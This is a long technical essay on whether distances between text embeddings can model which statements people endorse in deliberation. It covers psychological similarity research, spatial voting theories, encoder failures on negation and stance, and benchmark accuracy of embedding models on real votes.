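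The severe restriction comes from also fixing the person's position. Their ideal point is the embedding of what they wrote, and that point lies on the wrong side. Once the texts and the person are both fixed, only one of the A! possible rankings remains. Two people who submit the same sentence must then have the same preferences about everything else, even if one wrote it out of religious conviction and the other to save public money.

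When participants judge one another's texts, some combinations of preferences become impossible in any number of dimensions. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have each described the park they want. Ana cares only about the cost, and on cost Ben's text is closer to hers than Chloe's is. Ben cares only about trees, and prefers Chloe's text to Ana's. Chloe cares only about the playground, and prefers Ana's text to Ben's. If distance gave their preferences, we would have

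d(Ana, Ben) < d(Ana, Chloe) < d(Chloe, Ben) < d(Ben, Ana)

The inequalities begin and end with the same distance, so that distance would have to be smaller than itself. The min(I, A − 1) theorem doesn't remove this contradiction, because it would place each person somewhere other than at their own text. The contradiction follows from measuring distance the same way in both directions and treating each text as its author's ideal, regardless of how the encoder was trained.

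### Do human judgments of similarity behave like distances?

Long before text embeddings, psychologists represented objects as points and asked whether the distances between them fit people's judgments of similarity. *Features of Similarity* (Tversky, 1977) challenged the assumption that these judgments have three properties that every distance must have. An object's distance from itself is zero, and no other object is nearer to it. The distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a (symmetry). Going from a to c through b is never shorter than going directly, so d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c) (the triangle inequality).

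Tversky's best evidence was against symmetry. He drew up 21 pairs of countries in which one was more prominent, such as China and North Korea. Of 69 Israeli students who chose between two phrasings, 66 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse. Two further groups of 77 students rated the similarity of each pair on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. The average rating was higher when the students compared the less prominent country to the more prominent one. The effect also appeared when 32 people judged whether two letters flashed on a screen were the same. They wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the letter they were checking formed part of the standard letter, as F forms part of E, and 12.4% of the time in the reverse case.

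Tversky proposed to compare lists of features instead of points. In this contrast model, the similarity of a to b is

S(a, b) = θ·f(A ∩ B) − α·f(A − B) − β·f(B − A)

where A and B are the features of the two objects and f measures how salient a set of features is. Shared features raise similarity, and features that only one object has lower it. People focus on the first object named, so α is larger than β. Suppose two countries share features worth 3, the smaller has 1 of its own and the larger has 4. With θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the smaller country's similarity to the larger is 3 − 0.5 − 0.8 = 1.7. The larger country's similarity to the smaller is 3 − 2 − 0.2 = 0.8.

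Endorsement can be lopsided in the same way. Someone who wrote "Tax carbon at $50 a tonne" will probably endorse "We should act on climate change", but many people who wrote the second sentence would reject the first. A single distance between the two texts can't represent this difference. This need not matter within one person's ranking, since the model never compares the two directions, but it does matter when a program groups participants by the distances between their texts.

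Tversky was more cautious about the triangle inequality. His example, based on an idea from the psychologist William James, was that Jamaica is like Cuba because they are close on the map, and Cuba was like Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not alike at all. He thought this cast doubt on the inequality without necessarily refuting it, and pointed out that ordinal data could hardly refute it, since it concerns sums of distances. Tversky and Gati (1982), in *Similarity, separability, and the triangle inequality*, found a stronger test by adding a second property of ordinary distance. If b lies on the straight line between a and c, the distances from a to b and from b to c add up exactly to the distance from a to c. In experiments with house plants, parallelograms, schematic faces and histograms, objects that differed in two distinct attributes seemed less alike than the two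 properties together allow, given how different they seemed on each attribute alone. Euclidean distance has both properties, but people's judgments could satisfy only one or the other.

Yearsley, Barque-Duran and colleagues (2017), in *The triangle inequality constraint in similarity judgments*, tested the inequality directly, with 431 people recruited online. They first needed a rule for turning a similarity into a distance, and took it from the psychologist Roger Shepard, who held that similarity falls exponentially with distance. If Sim = e^−d, the triangle inequality becomes

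Sim(A, C) ≥ Sim(A, B) · Sim(B, C)

For Jamaica, Cuba and Russia, 41.4% of the participants broke this rule, against the 25% that random ratings would produce. The share who broke it was significantly above 25% in 4 of 19 sets of countries and 10 of 21 sets of other things, such as razor, knife and fork. The researchers picked the sets because they expected violations, so these figures are little evidence of how common violations are. After they excluded ratings that made a violation impossible, only 3 of the 19 sets of countries had a significant excess of violations, which was no longer clearly more than chance would produce. If similarity falls along a bell curve instead, the constraint on the ratings is weaker and some of the violations may disappear.

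Carol Krumhansl suggested a well-known defence of distance in 1978: people compare two objects only on the dimensions that matter for that pair, so Cuba and Russia are close on the political dimensions. Robert Nosofsky's later model gets the same effect by weighting dimensions according to attention. Yearsley and colleagues object that neither account predicts which dimensions people will use, so either can explain almost any result afterwards. This objection is weaker in a deliberation, where everyone knows the topic beforehand. Blair and colleagues' proposal to measure distance only along the directions that encode stance is a defence of this kind, in which the topic determines which directions count.

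Violations of the triangle inequality are also less of a problem for a utility model than for a model of similarity. The ideal-point formula uses squared distance, which violates the inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the two shorter squared distances add up to only 2. The formula can therefore represent two people who are each fairly content with a statement between their views but intensely dislike each other's views.

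One of these findings suggests that tracking similarity well can make a measure worse at tracking agreement. In *Representations of qualitative and quantitative dimensions*, Gati and Tversky asked 244 students to compare forms and figures, and found that adding the same new feature to both objects made them seem more alike. Straight-line distance should not change, because the objects don't differ on the added dimension. Cosine similarity does change, as people's judgments do. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0) have a cosine of −1, but adding a third coordinate of 2 to both raises it to 0.6. Two opponents in a debate, however, come no closer to endorsing each other if both begin with "I have thought about this for years".

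### Do voters choose the nearest candidate?

Political scientists have tested the distance model directly on preferences, with voters and candidates in place of participants and texts. In proximity theory, voters prefer the candidate whose position is closest to their own. George Rabinowitz and Stuart Elaine Macdonald proposed a rival, directional theory, in 1989. In their theory, voters see an issue as having two sides and want a candidate who is on their side and committed to it. If positions run from −5 to 5 with a neutral point at 0, a voter at v gets utility v · c from a candidate at c. A voter at 1 is closer to a candidate at −1 than to one at 4, but directional theory predicts a vote for the candidate at 4, who gives the voter a utility of 4 rather than −1. The theory also includes a "region of acceptability", and candidates extreme enough to fall outside it lose support.

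A third theory, discounting, still uses distance, but measures it to the outcome a voter expects instead of the policy a candidate promises. Voters expect a politician to deliver only part of what they promise, so the expected outcome is αQ + (1 − α)c, where Q is the present policy, c is the promised policy, and α lies between 0 and 1. A voter who wants health spending to rise by 5%, and expects any candidate to deliver half of what they promise, should vote for the one who promises 10%.

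By the time Tomz and Van Houweling published *Candidate Positioning and Voter Choice* in 2008, more than 50 articles, with data from over 20 countries, had tried to decide among these theories. The paper explains why they had settled so little. In most real contests, the theories predict a vote for the same candidate. On the usual seven-point survey scale, there are 196 combinations of positions for a voter and two candidates, and only two give an uncontroversial test of proximity against direction. Voters also tend to imagine that candidates they already like agree with them, which makes proximity look stronger than it is.

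They solved this with an experiment in which they chose the candidates' positions. They worked out every arrangement in which the three theories predict different votes. Then they asked a nationally representative sample of American adults for their views on federal health care policy, and used each person's answer to construct candidates on whom the theories disagreed. They estimated that 57.7% of people behaved as proximity voters, 27.6% as discounters and 14.7% as directional voters.

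So about 85% of voters judged by some distance, but nearly a third of those didn't use the distance to the candidate's stated position. Discounting may matter less in a deliberation, where nobody takes office and participants don't have to guess how much of a statement will be carried out. They might still discount if they see their votes as pressure on a government and support an extreme demand to get a moderate change. Directional voters are a problem for any system that looks for a text in the middle, because they prefer a forceful statement on their own side to a mild one closer to their own position.

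These shares come from one issue, and from people who knew exactly where the candidates stood and had no other information about them. In a survey experiment reported in *Issue Scales, Information Cues, and the Proximity and Directional Models*, Kropko and Banda also found that the way a survey describes candidates' positions can prompt people to use one rule or the other. If that carries over to free text, a statement that gives a figure may prompt people to judge how far it is from their own, while one that declares a side may prompt them to support or oppose it.

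The distance model has done worse in real elections. *Euclidean revealed preferences* (2013) tests whether voters' choices in three American national elections could have come from people who always pick the nearest candidate, and strongly rejects this in all three. *Representation in Congressional Campaigns* reports evidence for directional or discounted voting in US Senate elections, although Tomz and Van Houweling note that the data could not distinguish between the two. These results don't contradict the experiment, because voters in an election also respond to a candidate's honesty, competence and charm, which the experiment deliberately left out.

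Donald Stokes had made that objection to spatial models in 1963. He argued that parties don't take different positions on some issues, such as corruption, because everyone wants the same thing. The party that voters associate with honest government has an advantage across the whole electorate, however near or far each voter stands. Texts have valence too, since clear writing, a correct figure or a fair tone can win approval from people on both sides of a question.

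### Repairing the formula

The usual answer to unequal dimensions is a weighted distance:

U(x) = −(u − x)ᵀ M (u − x)

The matrix M holds a weight for each dimension on its diagonal, and its other entries let dimensions interact. It can therefore represent the preferences of the person who wants a carbon tax or an emissions cap but not both. If their ideal is (½, ½), both weights are 1 and the interaction is 0.9, either policy alone has a utility of −0.05, while having both or neither has a utility of −0.95. If M is the same for everyone, nothing else in the model has to change. As Blair and colleagues point out, one can build M into the encoder with a linear map and keep using ordinary distance.

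No choice of M can represent the preference of a bus passenger who minds paying a dollar more than they wanted to but not a dollar less, because the formula gives the same result for u + δ and u − δ. Weighted city-block distance has the same limitation. *Foundations of spatial preferences* (Eguia, 2011) works out exactly which preferences that distance can represent. A nonlinear map that stretches one side of the scale more than the other could represent the passenger's preference, but only if the same stretch suits everybody.

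For valence, one adds a quality score q(x) that belongs to the text:

U(x) = −‖u − x‖² + q(x)

In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Multidimensional Spatial Models of Elections*, Azrieli (2010) identifies two assumptions in models of this form: quality adds to the policy part of utility without altering it, and all voters agree on the quality scores. The second assumption is doubtful in a deliberation, since people often find a text fair and well argued because they agree with it.

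Quality can be represented as one extra dimension. Each text x gets a coordinate z with z² = C − q(x), where q(x) is its quality and C is a constant large enough to keep z² positive, and every person gets z = 0. This adds C − q(x) to the squared distance between a person and a text, so higher quality brings a text closer to everyone. The construction works only if people stay at zero while texts do not. If the same encoder places both, a person's z comes from the quality of their own writing, and the model predicts that people who write badly prefer bad writing.

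Directional theory suggests replacing the distance with the inner product ⟨u, x⟩. The expansion of the squared distance shows how closely the two are related. Leave out the part that depends only on the person, and the ideal-point model is

2⟨u, x⟩ − ‖x‖²

The first term is directional utility. The second is the same for every person, so it acts like a quality score that favours texts close to the origin. A proximity voter is in effect a directional voter who also penalises intensity.

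Ordinary text embeddings all have length 1, so ranking texts by distance or by inner product gives the same order. The rankings can differ only when distance is measured along a few chosen directions, where some texts have longer vectors than others. For a person at 0.2 on one such axis, a text at 0.3 is closer than one at 0.8, but the text at 0.8 has the larger inner product (0.16 against 0.06). Blair and colleagues found that the two models predict real votes about equally well.

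Personal weights are the hardest to supply. Carbonero and colleagues show that, for any one voter, you can stretch each axis by that voter's weights and then use plain distance. But each voter needs a different stretch, so a single map no longer works for everyone. You also have to estimate the weights. In 20 dimensions, a full matrix M has 210 separate entries for each person, but participants in the abortion survey that Blair and colleagues use gave only five ratings each.

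## Why do texts with opposite views get similar embeddings?

Ordinary encoders misrank so many real triplets partly because of how they are trained and partly because of how language works. A shortage of dimensions cannot explain these errors. An encoder learns to recognise what a text is about, which rarely requires information about the side it takes. People can also reverse a statement by changing a word or two, while restating it in other words takes a new sentence. A text that contradicts an opinion can therefore be worded more like it than a text that agrees.

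### What training leaves out

In contrastive training, most of the negatives for a text are other texts from the same batch, which are nearly always about something else. Suppose a text has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its positive and 0.6 with each of 1,000 such negatives, and the temperature is 0.01. Each negative then has e⁻²⁰ times the weight of the positive in the loss formula, or about two billionths, and the loss is about 0.000002. The model can get the loss this low by distinguishing topics alone, so learning which side each text takes would barely reduce it further. Hard negatives make the task more difficult, but a passage can be a hard negative because it fails to answer a question, and it need not express an opposing view.

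The human scores used to test encoders have a similar gap. Cao (2025) points out in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* that the usual similarity scale doesn't take negation into account.

Cao took sentence pairs that people had scored on this scale, used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether encoders put that sentence closer to its negation or to its original partner. Averaged over the encoders, the negation was closer in 99% of cases when people had rated the pair very dissimilar, 52% when they had rated it roughly equivalent, and 23% when they had given it one of the highest scores. One high-scoring pair was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" and "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people rated 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine encoders put the first sentence closer to its negation than to the second sentence,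 and the ninth gave both the same cosine. Yet the study's eight main encoders do well on the standard test, with correlations of 84 to 89 (out of 100) between their cosines and the human scores.

### Opposites share more words than paraphrases

One can measure the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of distinct words they share by the number that occur in either. In the legal/illegal example, the anchor and the reversed text share 14 of 18 words, an overlap of 0.78. The anchor and the reworded text share only the word "to", 1 of 28, which is an overlap of 0.04. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found a similar pattern in a small collection of instructions and hypotheses, where overlap with the original averaged 0.72 for reversed sentences and 0.06 for faithful rewrites.

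In a long sentence, a single "not" is an even smaller change. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a 44-word sentence about Fulbright grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gives a cosine of 0.96 with the original. When one of the two sentences is also negated, the cosine rises to 0.98. Encoders differ a good deal in how they handle negation. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) compared negations with harmless edits to the same sentences. A Dutch-developed encoder from GroNLP mostly placed the negations farther from the originals than the harmless edits, while FastText, an older method based on word vectors, placed them closer.

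### A test that punishes counting words

*It Is Not Easy To Detect Paraphrases* (Vahtola, Creutz and Tiedemann, 2022) introduces SemAntoNeg, a benchmark built from negations and antonyms. It has 3,152 items, each with an input sentence and three options. For "I'm guilty", the options are "I'm innocent", "I'm not guilty" and "I'm not innocent". Only the last has the same meaning as the input, because the antonym and the "not" cancel out. The encoder embeds all four sentences, and the option with the highest cosine similarity to the input is taken as its answer.

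Guessing would score 33.3%. An encoder that measured only word overlap would score zero, since the correct option always has the least overlap with the input. Vahtola and colleagues tested 114 models, among them:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 1.9% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 31.9% |
| all-roberta-large-v1 | 35.4% |
| sentence-t5-base | 67.2% |
| sentence-t5-xl | 81.2% |
| roberta-large-nli-mean-tokens | 93.6% |

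The first of these models was the most downloaded in its library, and its score is close to what word counting would give. Vahtola and colleagues examined the errors of paraphrase models that scored below chance and found that they mostly picked the option that only added or removed "not".

Training data made a large difference. The best model was trained on examples of logical inference, which include contradictions, and all 15 models trained this way scored at least 66%. Models trained to recognise paraphrases reached 79.9% at most, perhaps because paraphrase collections are mostly synonyms. Vahtola and colleagues thought the Sentence-T5 results showed that larger size helps. But Sentence-T5 was also trained with contradictions as negative examples in its second stage, and its smallest version easily beats all-roberta-large-v1, a larger model trained for a broad mix of tasks.

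Newer encoders do better on average, but results vary. The eight that Cao tested averaged 58.6%. Among three built on large language models, gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct scored 81.8%, but SFR-Embedding-2_R, also a seven-billion-parameter model, scored only 58.5%.

A good score on these items doesn't guarantee that a model handles opinions well. The items are short sentences in which "not" applies to an adjective, and more than 270 of the inputs contain the word "good". Sentence-T5-XL gets 81.2% of the items right, but it misranks the legal/illegal example and gets only about half right when participants' own opinions are reworded and reversed in the same way.

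### Telling the encoder which side to find

Some recent encoders accept an instruction along with the text, so a user could simply ask for one side. Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026), in *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, tested this with queries that combined an instruction, such as "Find statements endorsing" or "Find statements rejecting", with a claim. If a claim had four arguments on the requested side, they took the four arguments with the highest cosines and counted how many were correct. On 71 claims, the results were:

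| Encoder | Right side | Wrong side | Other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| BGE-Large | 41.9% | 38.1% | 19.9% |
| Instructor-XL | 53.1% | 45.9% | 1.0% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 59.7% | 39.7% | 0.7% |

An encoder that found the right claim but ignored the side would get about half of the arguments right. Qwen3-Embedding-8B found the right claim more than 99% of the time, so the instruction improved its choice of side from about 50% correct to 60%. On a separate set of 750 claims, 33.5% of the arguments it returned were still on the wrong side.

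To see which words mattered, Sparacino and colleagues deleted words from the query one at a time. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, removing the word that named the side raised the query's cosine similarity with arguments on the other side by only 0.036 on average. Words in the claim accounted for 75% of all the changes in cosine similarity, and words in the instruction accounted for the rest. This split is weaker evidence than the 0.036 rise because it adds up the changes over all the words, which gives a longer claim a larger share.

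Supporting and attacking arguments in this collection had similar embeddings because they were about the same claim. Shared wording cannot be the main reason for these errors, since the average word overlap between the two sides was only 0.09.

Encoding the query and the argument as separate vectors doesn't fully explain the problem either. Sparacino and colleagues also tried a reranker, a model that reads the two together, and it reduced the share of wrong-side arguments only from 39.7% to 38.5%. When they retrained the encoder with wrong-side arguments as negative examples, the share fell to 2.0%.

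The same training made the encoder worse at telling topics apart. On another set of claims, the share of arguments that took the requested side but concerned a different claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Every negative now shared the positive's topic, so the training no longer rewarded the encoder for distinguishing topics. Replacing two-thirds of these negatives with arguments about other claims partly reversed the decline. In each case, the encoder got better at the distinction that separated its positives from its negatives.

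### When cosine values are arbitrary

Training can also leave the cosines between embeddings undetermined. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) proved this in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* for linear matrix factorisation, a type of recommendation model. The model gives every user and item a vector and predicts a user's interest in an item from the inner product of their vectors.

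Two items with the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every item by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, the inner products between users and items stay the same, and so do the predictions. But the two items are now at (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8. If the model has as many dimensions as there are items, one such rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of 0.

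The proof applies when training penalises only the size of the product of the user and item matrices, which the stretch leaves unchanged. If training penalises each matrix separately, the stretch changes the penalty, and the cosines have unique values. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, which include all modern text encoders, but don't prove it.

The proof does not carry over to contrastive encoders because their loss contains the cosine itself, so changing the cosines would generally change the loss. Bouhsine tries to prove more generally that no stretch is possible once every item vector must have length 1, but there are exceptions. For example, if two items are at (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), multiplying their first coordinates by √1.5 and their second by √0.5 keeps both lengths at 1 but raises their cosine from 0 to 0.5. Such exceptions require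 an unusually regular arrangement of vectors, which a large collection of real texts is very unlikely to have.

Steck and colleagues' result therefore doesn't explain why an encoder puts opposing opinions close together.

### The two parts of a cosine

Blair and colleagues separate the part of the cosine that concerns preference from the rest. The few directions that carry stance and values on a topic form the preference subspace, S. Any embedding x is the sum of a part inside S and a part at right angles to it, the nuisance component, which carries wording and style:

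x = x_S + x_⊥

Embeddings have length 1, so the cosine of the anchor a and a text x is their inner product. Multiplying it out gives four terms. Two of them combine a part inside S with a part outside it, and these are zero because the parts are at right angles. What remains is

cos(a, x) = ⟨a_S, x_S⟩ + ⟨a_⊥, x_⊥⟩

For a text p that the person prefers and a text n that they like less, the margin is

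cos(a, p) − cos(a, n) = ⟨a_S, p_S − n_S⟩ + ⟨a_⊥, p_⊥ − n_⊥⟩

The first term is the preference part and the second is the nuisance part. Cosine gives each a weight of one. A component that both texts share equally with the anchor, such as the general topic of the debate, cancels out, so within a single debate the nuisance part comes from differences in wording, style and detail.

In the ideal-point model, only distance inside S matters, so U(x) = −‖a_S − x_S‖². Expanding the squares gives

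U(p) − U(n) = 2⟨a_S, p_S − n_S⟩ + ‖n_S‖² − ‖p_S‖²

This margin has twice the preference part and no nuisance part. It also has a term for the lengths of the two statements' embeddings inside S, which depend on how strongly each statement expresses a stance. Cosine similarity does not include this term.

The length term can decide the ranking. For a person at 0.2 choosing between texts at 0.3 and 0.8, twice the preference part is −0.20, which favours the wrong text. The length term adds 0.64 − 0.09 = 0.55, giving a margin of +0.35 in favour of the correct text. Removing the nuisance part from cosine would not be enough to rank these texts correctly. In Blair and colleagues' tests, however, leaving out the length term worsened results only on reworded and reversed opinions.

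### An example with three vectors

The following vectors reproduce the problem in the legal/illegal example. The first coordinate is stance, and the other two are wording:

| Text | Stance | Wording 1 | Wording 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.3 | 0.954 | 0 |
| Reversed | −0.3 | 0.954 | 0 |
| Reworded | 0.3 | 0.572 | 0.763 |

The reversed text has a cosine of −0.09 + 0.91 = 0.82 with the anchor. The reworded text has 0.09 + 0.55 = 0.64, so the wrong text wins. The two parts of the margin are

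- preference: 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.3) = +0.18
- nuisance: 0.954 × (0.572 − 0.954) = −0.364

They add up to −0.184. Both texts have the same length inside S, so the margin in the ideal-point model is 2 × 0.18 = 0.36, and the model ranks the reworded text higher.

If the nuisance part had a weight of λ instead of 1, the margin would be 0.18 − 0.364λ. The ranking would then be right only if λ were below about 0.49. Some kinds of retraining aim to lower this weight.

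Giving stance a larger share of the embedding would also work. In the example, stance accounts for only 9% of each vector's squared length. If the stance coordinate has size s and the wording coordinates shrink in proportion to keep the vector's length at 1, the margin is 2.4s² − 0.4, which is positive when stance accounts for more than a sixth of the squared length.

Cosine can also give the right answer mainly because of wording. If the two texts swap wording, so that the one that agrees with the anchor repeats its words and the one that disagrees uses new ones, the nuisance part becomes +0.364 and the margin becomes +0.544. The margin is correct, but two-thirds of it comes from wording. People who agree often use the same words, so testing an encoder on votes from a real debate can make it look more sensitive to stance than it is.

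### Is stance in the embedding at all?

Lowering the nuisance weight can help only if the embedding encodes stance. There is good evidence that it encodes negation. Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with the same word overlap. In the two strongest of nine encoder set-ups, a random paraphrase pair had a higher cosine than a random reversal pair between 79% and 90% of the time. Each comparison used only ten pairs of each kind, so these figures are rough.

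*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined negation in models that match images with captions. Adding "not" to the name of a thing moved the text's vector by 31% of the vector's length, and the direction was similar for different things. But images with and without the thing had almost the same average position along that direction, so the shift had little effect on which images matched the caption.

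Cao reweighted the coordinates of text embeddings without retraining the encoders. A cosine is a sum with one term for each coordinate. For each coordinate, Cao calculated how much its term favoured the true paraphrase over the negated sentence, averaged this over a set of training examples, and gave larger weights to the coordinates that helped most. With 200 training examples from SemAntoNeg, the average accuracy of eight encoders on the remaining items rose from 59.2% to 73.7%, and with 1,000 it reached 75.2%. New weights can't add information that the embeddings lack, so the embeddings must already have contained much of the information the test requires.

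The weights that Cao learned from sentences with a simple added "not" didn't transfer well to SemAntoNeg, where negations and antonyms interact. They improved the same eight encoders by only 2.4 points. Opinions vary far more than either set of sentences, and someone can oppose a policy without using a negative word. Weights that pick out "not" may therefore miss much of what separates the two sides of a debate.

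## How well does the distance in ordinary embeddings predict what people approve?

In a real discussion, most of the statements people vote on come from others and differ from their own opinion in several ways at once. Voters seldom have to choose between a paraphrase of their opinion and its exact reversal, so an embedding model that fails on reversals could still predict many of their votes. Blair and colleagues tested 25 existing models, and the best put the preferred statement closer 65.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

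### Eleven sets of votes and ratings

The test uses 11 datasets with 1,462 participants, 3,958 statements and about 1.46 million triplets. Three are surveys from research on generative social choice, two on abortion and one on chatbots that adapt to their users. Participants in these surveys explained their views in their own words and rated AI-written statements. Three more datasets come from Remesh discussions of campus protests, foreign intervention and the right to assemble, and the other five are Polis conversations.

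Each participant contributes one triplet for every pair of statements to which they gave different votes or ratings. Someone who approved 100 statements and rejected 60 contributes 6,000 triplets from 160 votes. The Polis conversation about Bowling Green supplies 1,363,191 triplets, 93% of the total, from 222 people. To keep it from dominating the overall accuracy, Blair and colleagues calculate accuracy separately for each of the 11 datasets and average the results with equal weight.

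Remesh participants vote on only a few of the comments. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025) used some of the same data in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* and filled in the missing votes with Remesh's own predictions. The triplets in the main test must have come from votes that people actually cast, because there are fewer than 100 per person on each Remesh topic, and predicted votes on all the comments would have produced many thousands.

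The anchors also have weaknesses. In the second abortion survey, participants explained their ratings but wrote no general statement of their views, so an anchor could include a person's comment on one of the two statements that the encoder has to rank. Blair and colleagues remove such comments when they correlate similarity with ratings, but they don't describe doing so for the triplets.

Polis records authors as agreeing with their own comments without asking them. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) uses authors' other votes to predict whether they would have agreed if asked. Of the 6,980 comments with enough data for a prediction, it predicts that 18.5% would be rejected by their own authors. The method is rough, and on average it predicts only slightly more support for an author's own comment than for the next one they voted on, so many of the predicted rejections may be errors. Still,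 some anchors probably don't express what their authors think.

People who vote without writing have no anchor, so the test leaves them out. For Polis, it includes only people who wrote at least one comment and voted on at least five others. If people who write hold firmer or more consistent views than those who only vote, the results will overstate how well distance would predict approval across a whole community.

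### Approval rises with similarity

For the eight datasets with agree/disagree votes, Blair and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each participant's text and every statement that participant had voted on, then sorted the pairs into fifths by similarity. With each of four encoders, approval rose from each fifth to the next and was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the most similar fifth than in the least similar. Approval rates ranged from roughly 40% to 60%, so people still rejected about two in five of the statements most similar to their own text.

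With a rise of this size, distance ranks statements by approval only weakly. Suppose approval climbs in equal steps from 42% in the farthest fifth to 60% in the nearest. If we draw one approved and one rejected statement at random, the approved one is in a nearer fifth 47% of the time, and the two are in the same fifth 20% of the time. If we count half of the ties as correct, distance identifies the approved statement 57% of the time.

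Part of the rise could also come from differences between discussions, because the figures pool all eight datasets. If one discussion has more similar texts and more agreement than another, the nearest fifths will have higher approval rates even if distance doesn't predict approval within either discussion. Approval rates do differ a good deal between discussions. In the Remesh discussion of the right to assemble, for example, participants approved about 78% of the comments by people whose texts resembled theirs. Triplets avoid this problem because each one compares two statements for the same person.

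### Twenty-five models, eleven topics

Sentence-T5-XL had the highest average, 65.2%. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 62.9%, and Voyage AI's voyage-4-large, from January 2026, scored 60.5%. Most of the others scored between 55% and 60%, and Stella-en-1.5B came last with 52.7%. Sentence-T5 dates from 2021, so newer encoders have no clear advantage on this task. Size helped within the Sentence-T5 family, where the three versions scored 59.9%, 62.5% and 65.2% from smallest to largest. The family's training on contradictions may also have helped.

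Two of the models accept instructions, so Blair and colleagues asked them to find statements that "share the same stance and underlying values", but this barely changed their scores. Qwen2 scored 53.8% with both this instruction and its standard one for web searches, while Stella scored 52.7% with this instruction and 52.8% with its standard one for comparing sentences.

Accuracy varied much more between topics than between the leading models. The following table gives the results for Sentence-T5-XL on the 442 participants held out for testing. "By triplet" counts every triplet in a dataset equally, so people who voted more have more influence. "By person" averages the participants' individual accuracies.

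| Dataset | Participants | Tested | By triplet | By person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 100 | 30 | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Abortion, second survey | 100 | 30 | 70.5% | 71.8% |
| Chatbot personalisation | 100 | 30 | 69.7% | 65.1% |
| Campus protests | 298 | 90 | 65.8% | 63.7% |
| Foreign intervention | 289 | 87 | 61.1% | 62.2% |
| Right to assemble | 295 | 89 | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Seattle minimum wage | 13 | 4 | 60.7% | 70.4% |
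| Bowling Green | 222 | 67 | 57.6% | 61.1% |
| Brexit | 11 | 4 | 56.4% | 69.9% |
| Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 6 | 55.5% | 50.7% |
| Universal basic income | 15 | 5 | 69.2% | 55.0% |

The first abortion survey is a favourable test for the encoder because participants wrote at some length about an issue with two familiar sides and rated just five statements. Polis comments are much shorter, and a single sentence about voting reform may give little indication of which other reforms its author would support. None of the 25 models scored above 57.5% on Canadian electoral reform.

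But the Canadian result rests on six people, and four of the Polis datasets have only 19 test participants in total. With so few people, the results can reverse depending on whether accuracy is calculated by triplet or by person. Sentence-T5-XL does much better on universal basic income than on Brexit by triplet (69.2% against 56.4%), but much worse by person (55.0% against 69.9%). The table therefore gives good reason to think that accuracy depends on the topic and the kind of text, but little idea of how hard those four topics are.

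These 19 people also account for four-elevenths of the weight in the overall average. Without their datasets, Sentence-T5-XL averages 68.0%, text-embedding-3-large 66.3% and voyage-4-large 64.0%. If all triplets counted equally, Bowling Green would dominate and Sentence-T5-XL's average would fall to about 58%, assuming the test data have the same proportions as the full data. Averaged over all 442 people, Sentence-T5-XL scores 65.6%, probably the best single figure for how well it does with a typical participant.

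### When wording and opinion conflict

Blair and colleagues also built 875 hard triplets. GPT-4o rewrote participants' own texts in two ways, as in the legal/illegal example. One version kept the opinion but changed the words, and the other kept most of the words but reversed the opinion. When GPT-4o rewrote 2,000 other texts with the same prompt, the word overlap with the original averaged 0.12 for the reworded versions and 0.70 for the reversed ones. The encoders did far worse on these triplets than on real votes:

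| Encoder | Real votes and ratings | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |

An encoder that only measured word overlap would score close to zero, as on the SemAntoNeg benchmark, and BGE-large and all-mpnet-base score nearly that low. Sentence-T5-XL, whose result Blair and colleagues describe as near chance, overcomes a large difference in wording about half the time. It could hardly do so unless its distances carried a good deal of information about stance.

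No participant voted on the rewritten texts, so the correct answers depend on GPT-4o having followed its instructions. It sometimes followed them loosely, as in the legal/illegal example. A few doubtful items could shift Sentence-T5-XL's score somewhat, but they cannot explain a score of 6.3%.

### Does the accuracy on real votes come from wording?

Blair and colleagues infer from the gap between the two columns that the signal in real votes comes "almost entirely from a nuisance component" that happens to correlate with preference. In their view, an encoder predicts votes from wording and style because people who agree tend to write alike, and it fails when they don't.

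The scores do not establish this. For example, an encoder's preference part might favour the right text by an average of 0.02 in real triplets, where the two statements often differ only a little in stance, and by 0.06 in hard triplets, where the stances are opposite. Suppose the nuisance part has a standard deviation of 0.1 in both kinds of triplet, but averages zero in real triplets and favours the reversed text by an average of 0.21 in hard ones. The total margin then averages +0.02 in real triplets and −0.15 in hard ones. If the margins follow a bell curve, the encoder ranks 58% of the real triplets and 7% of the hard ones correctly.

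These scores closely resemble those of all-mpnet-base and BGE-large, but all of this encoder's success on real votes comes from its preference part. A second encoder with no preference part would get the same scores if its nuisance part averaged +0.02 in real triplets and −0.15 in hard ones, with the same spread. Hard triplets show whether the preference part or the nuisance part has the larger effect when they conflict, but not how much each contributes to predicting ordinary votes.

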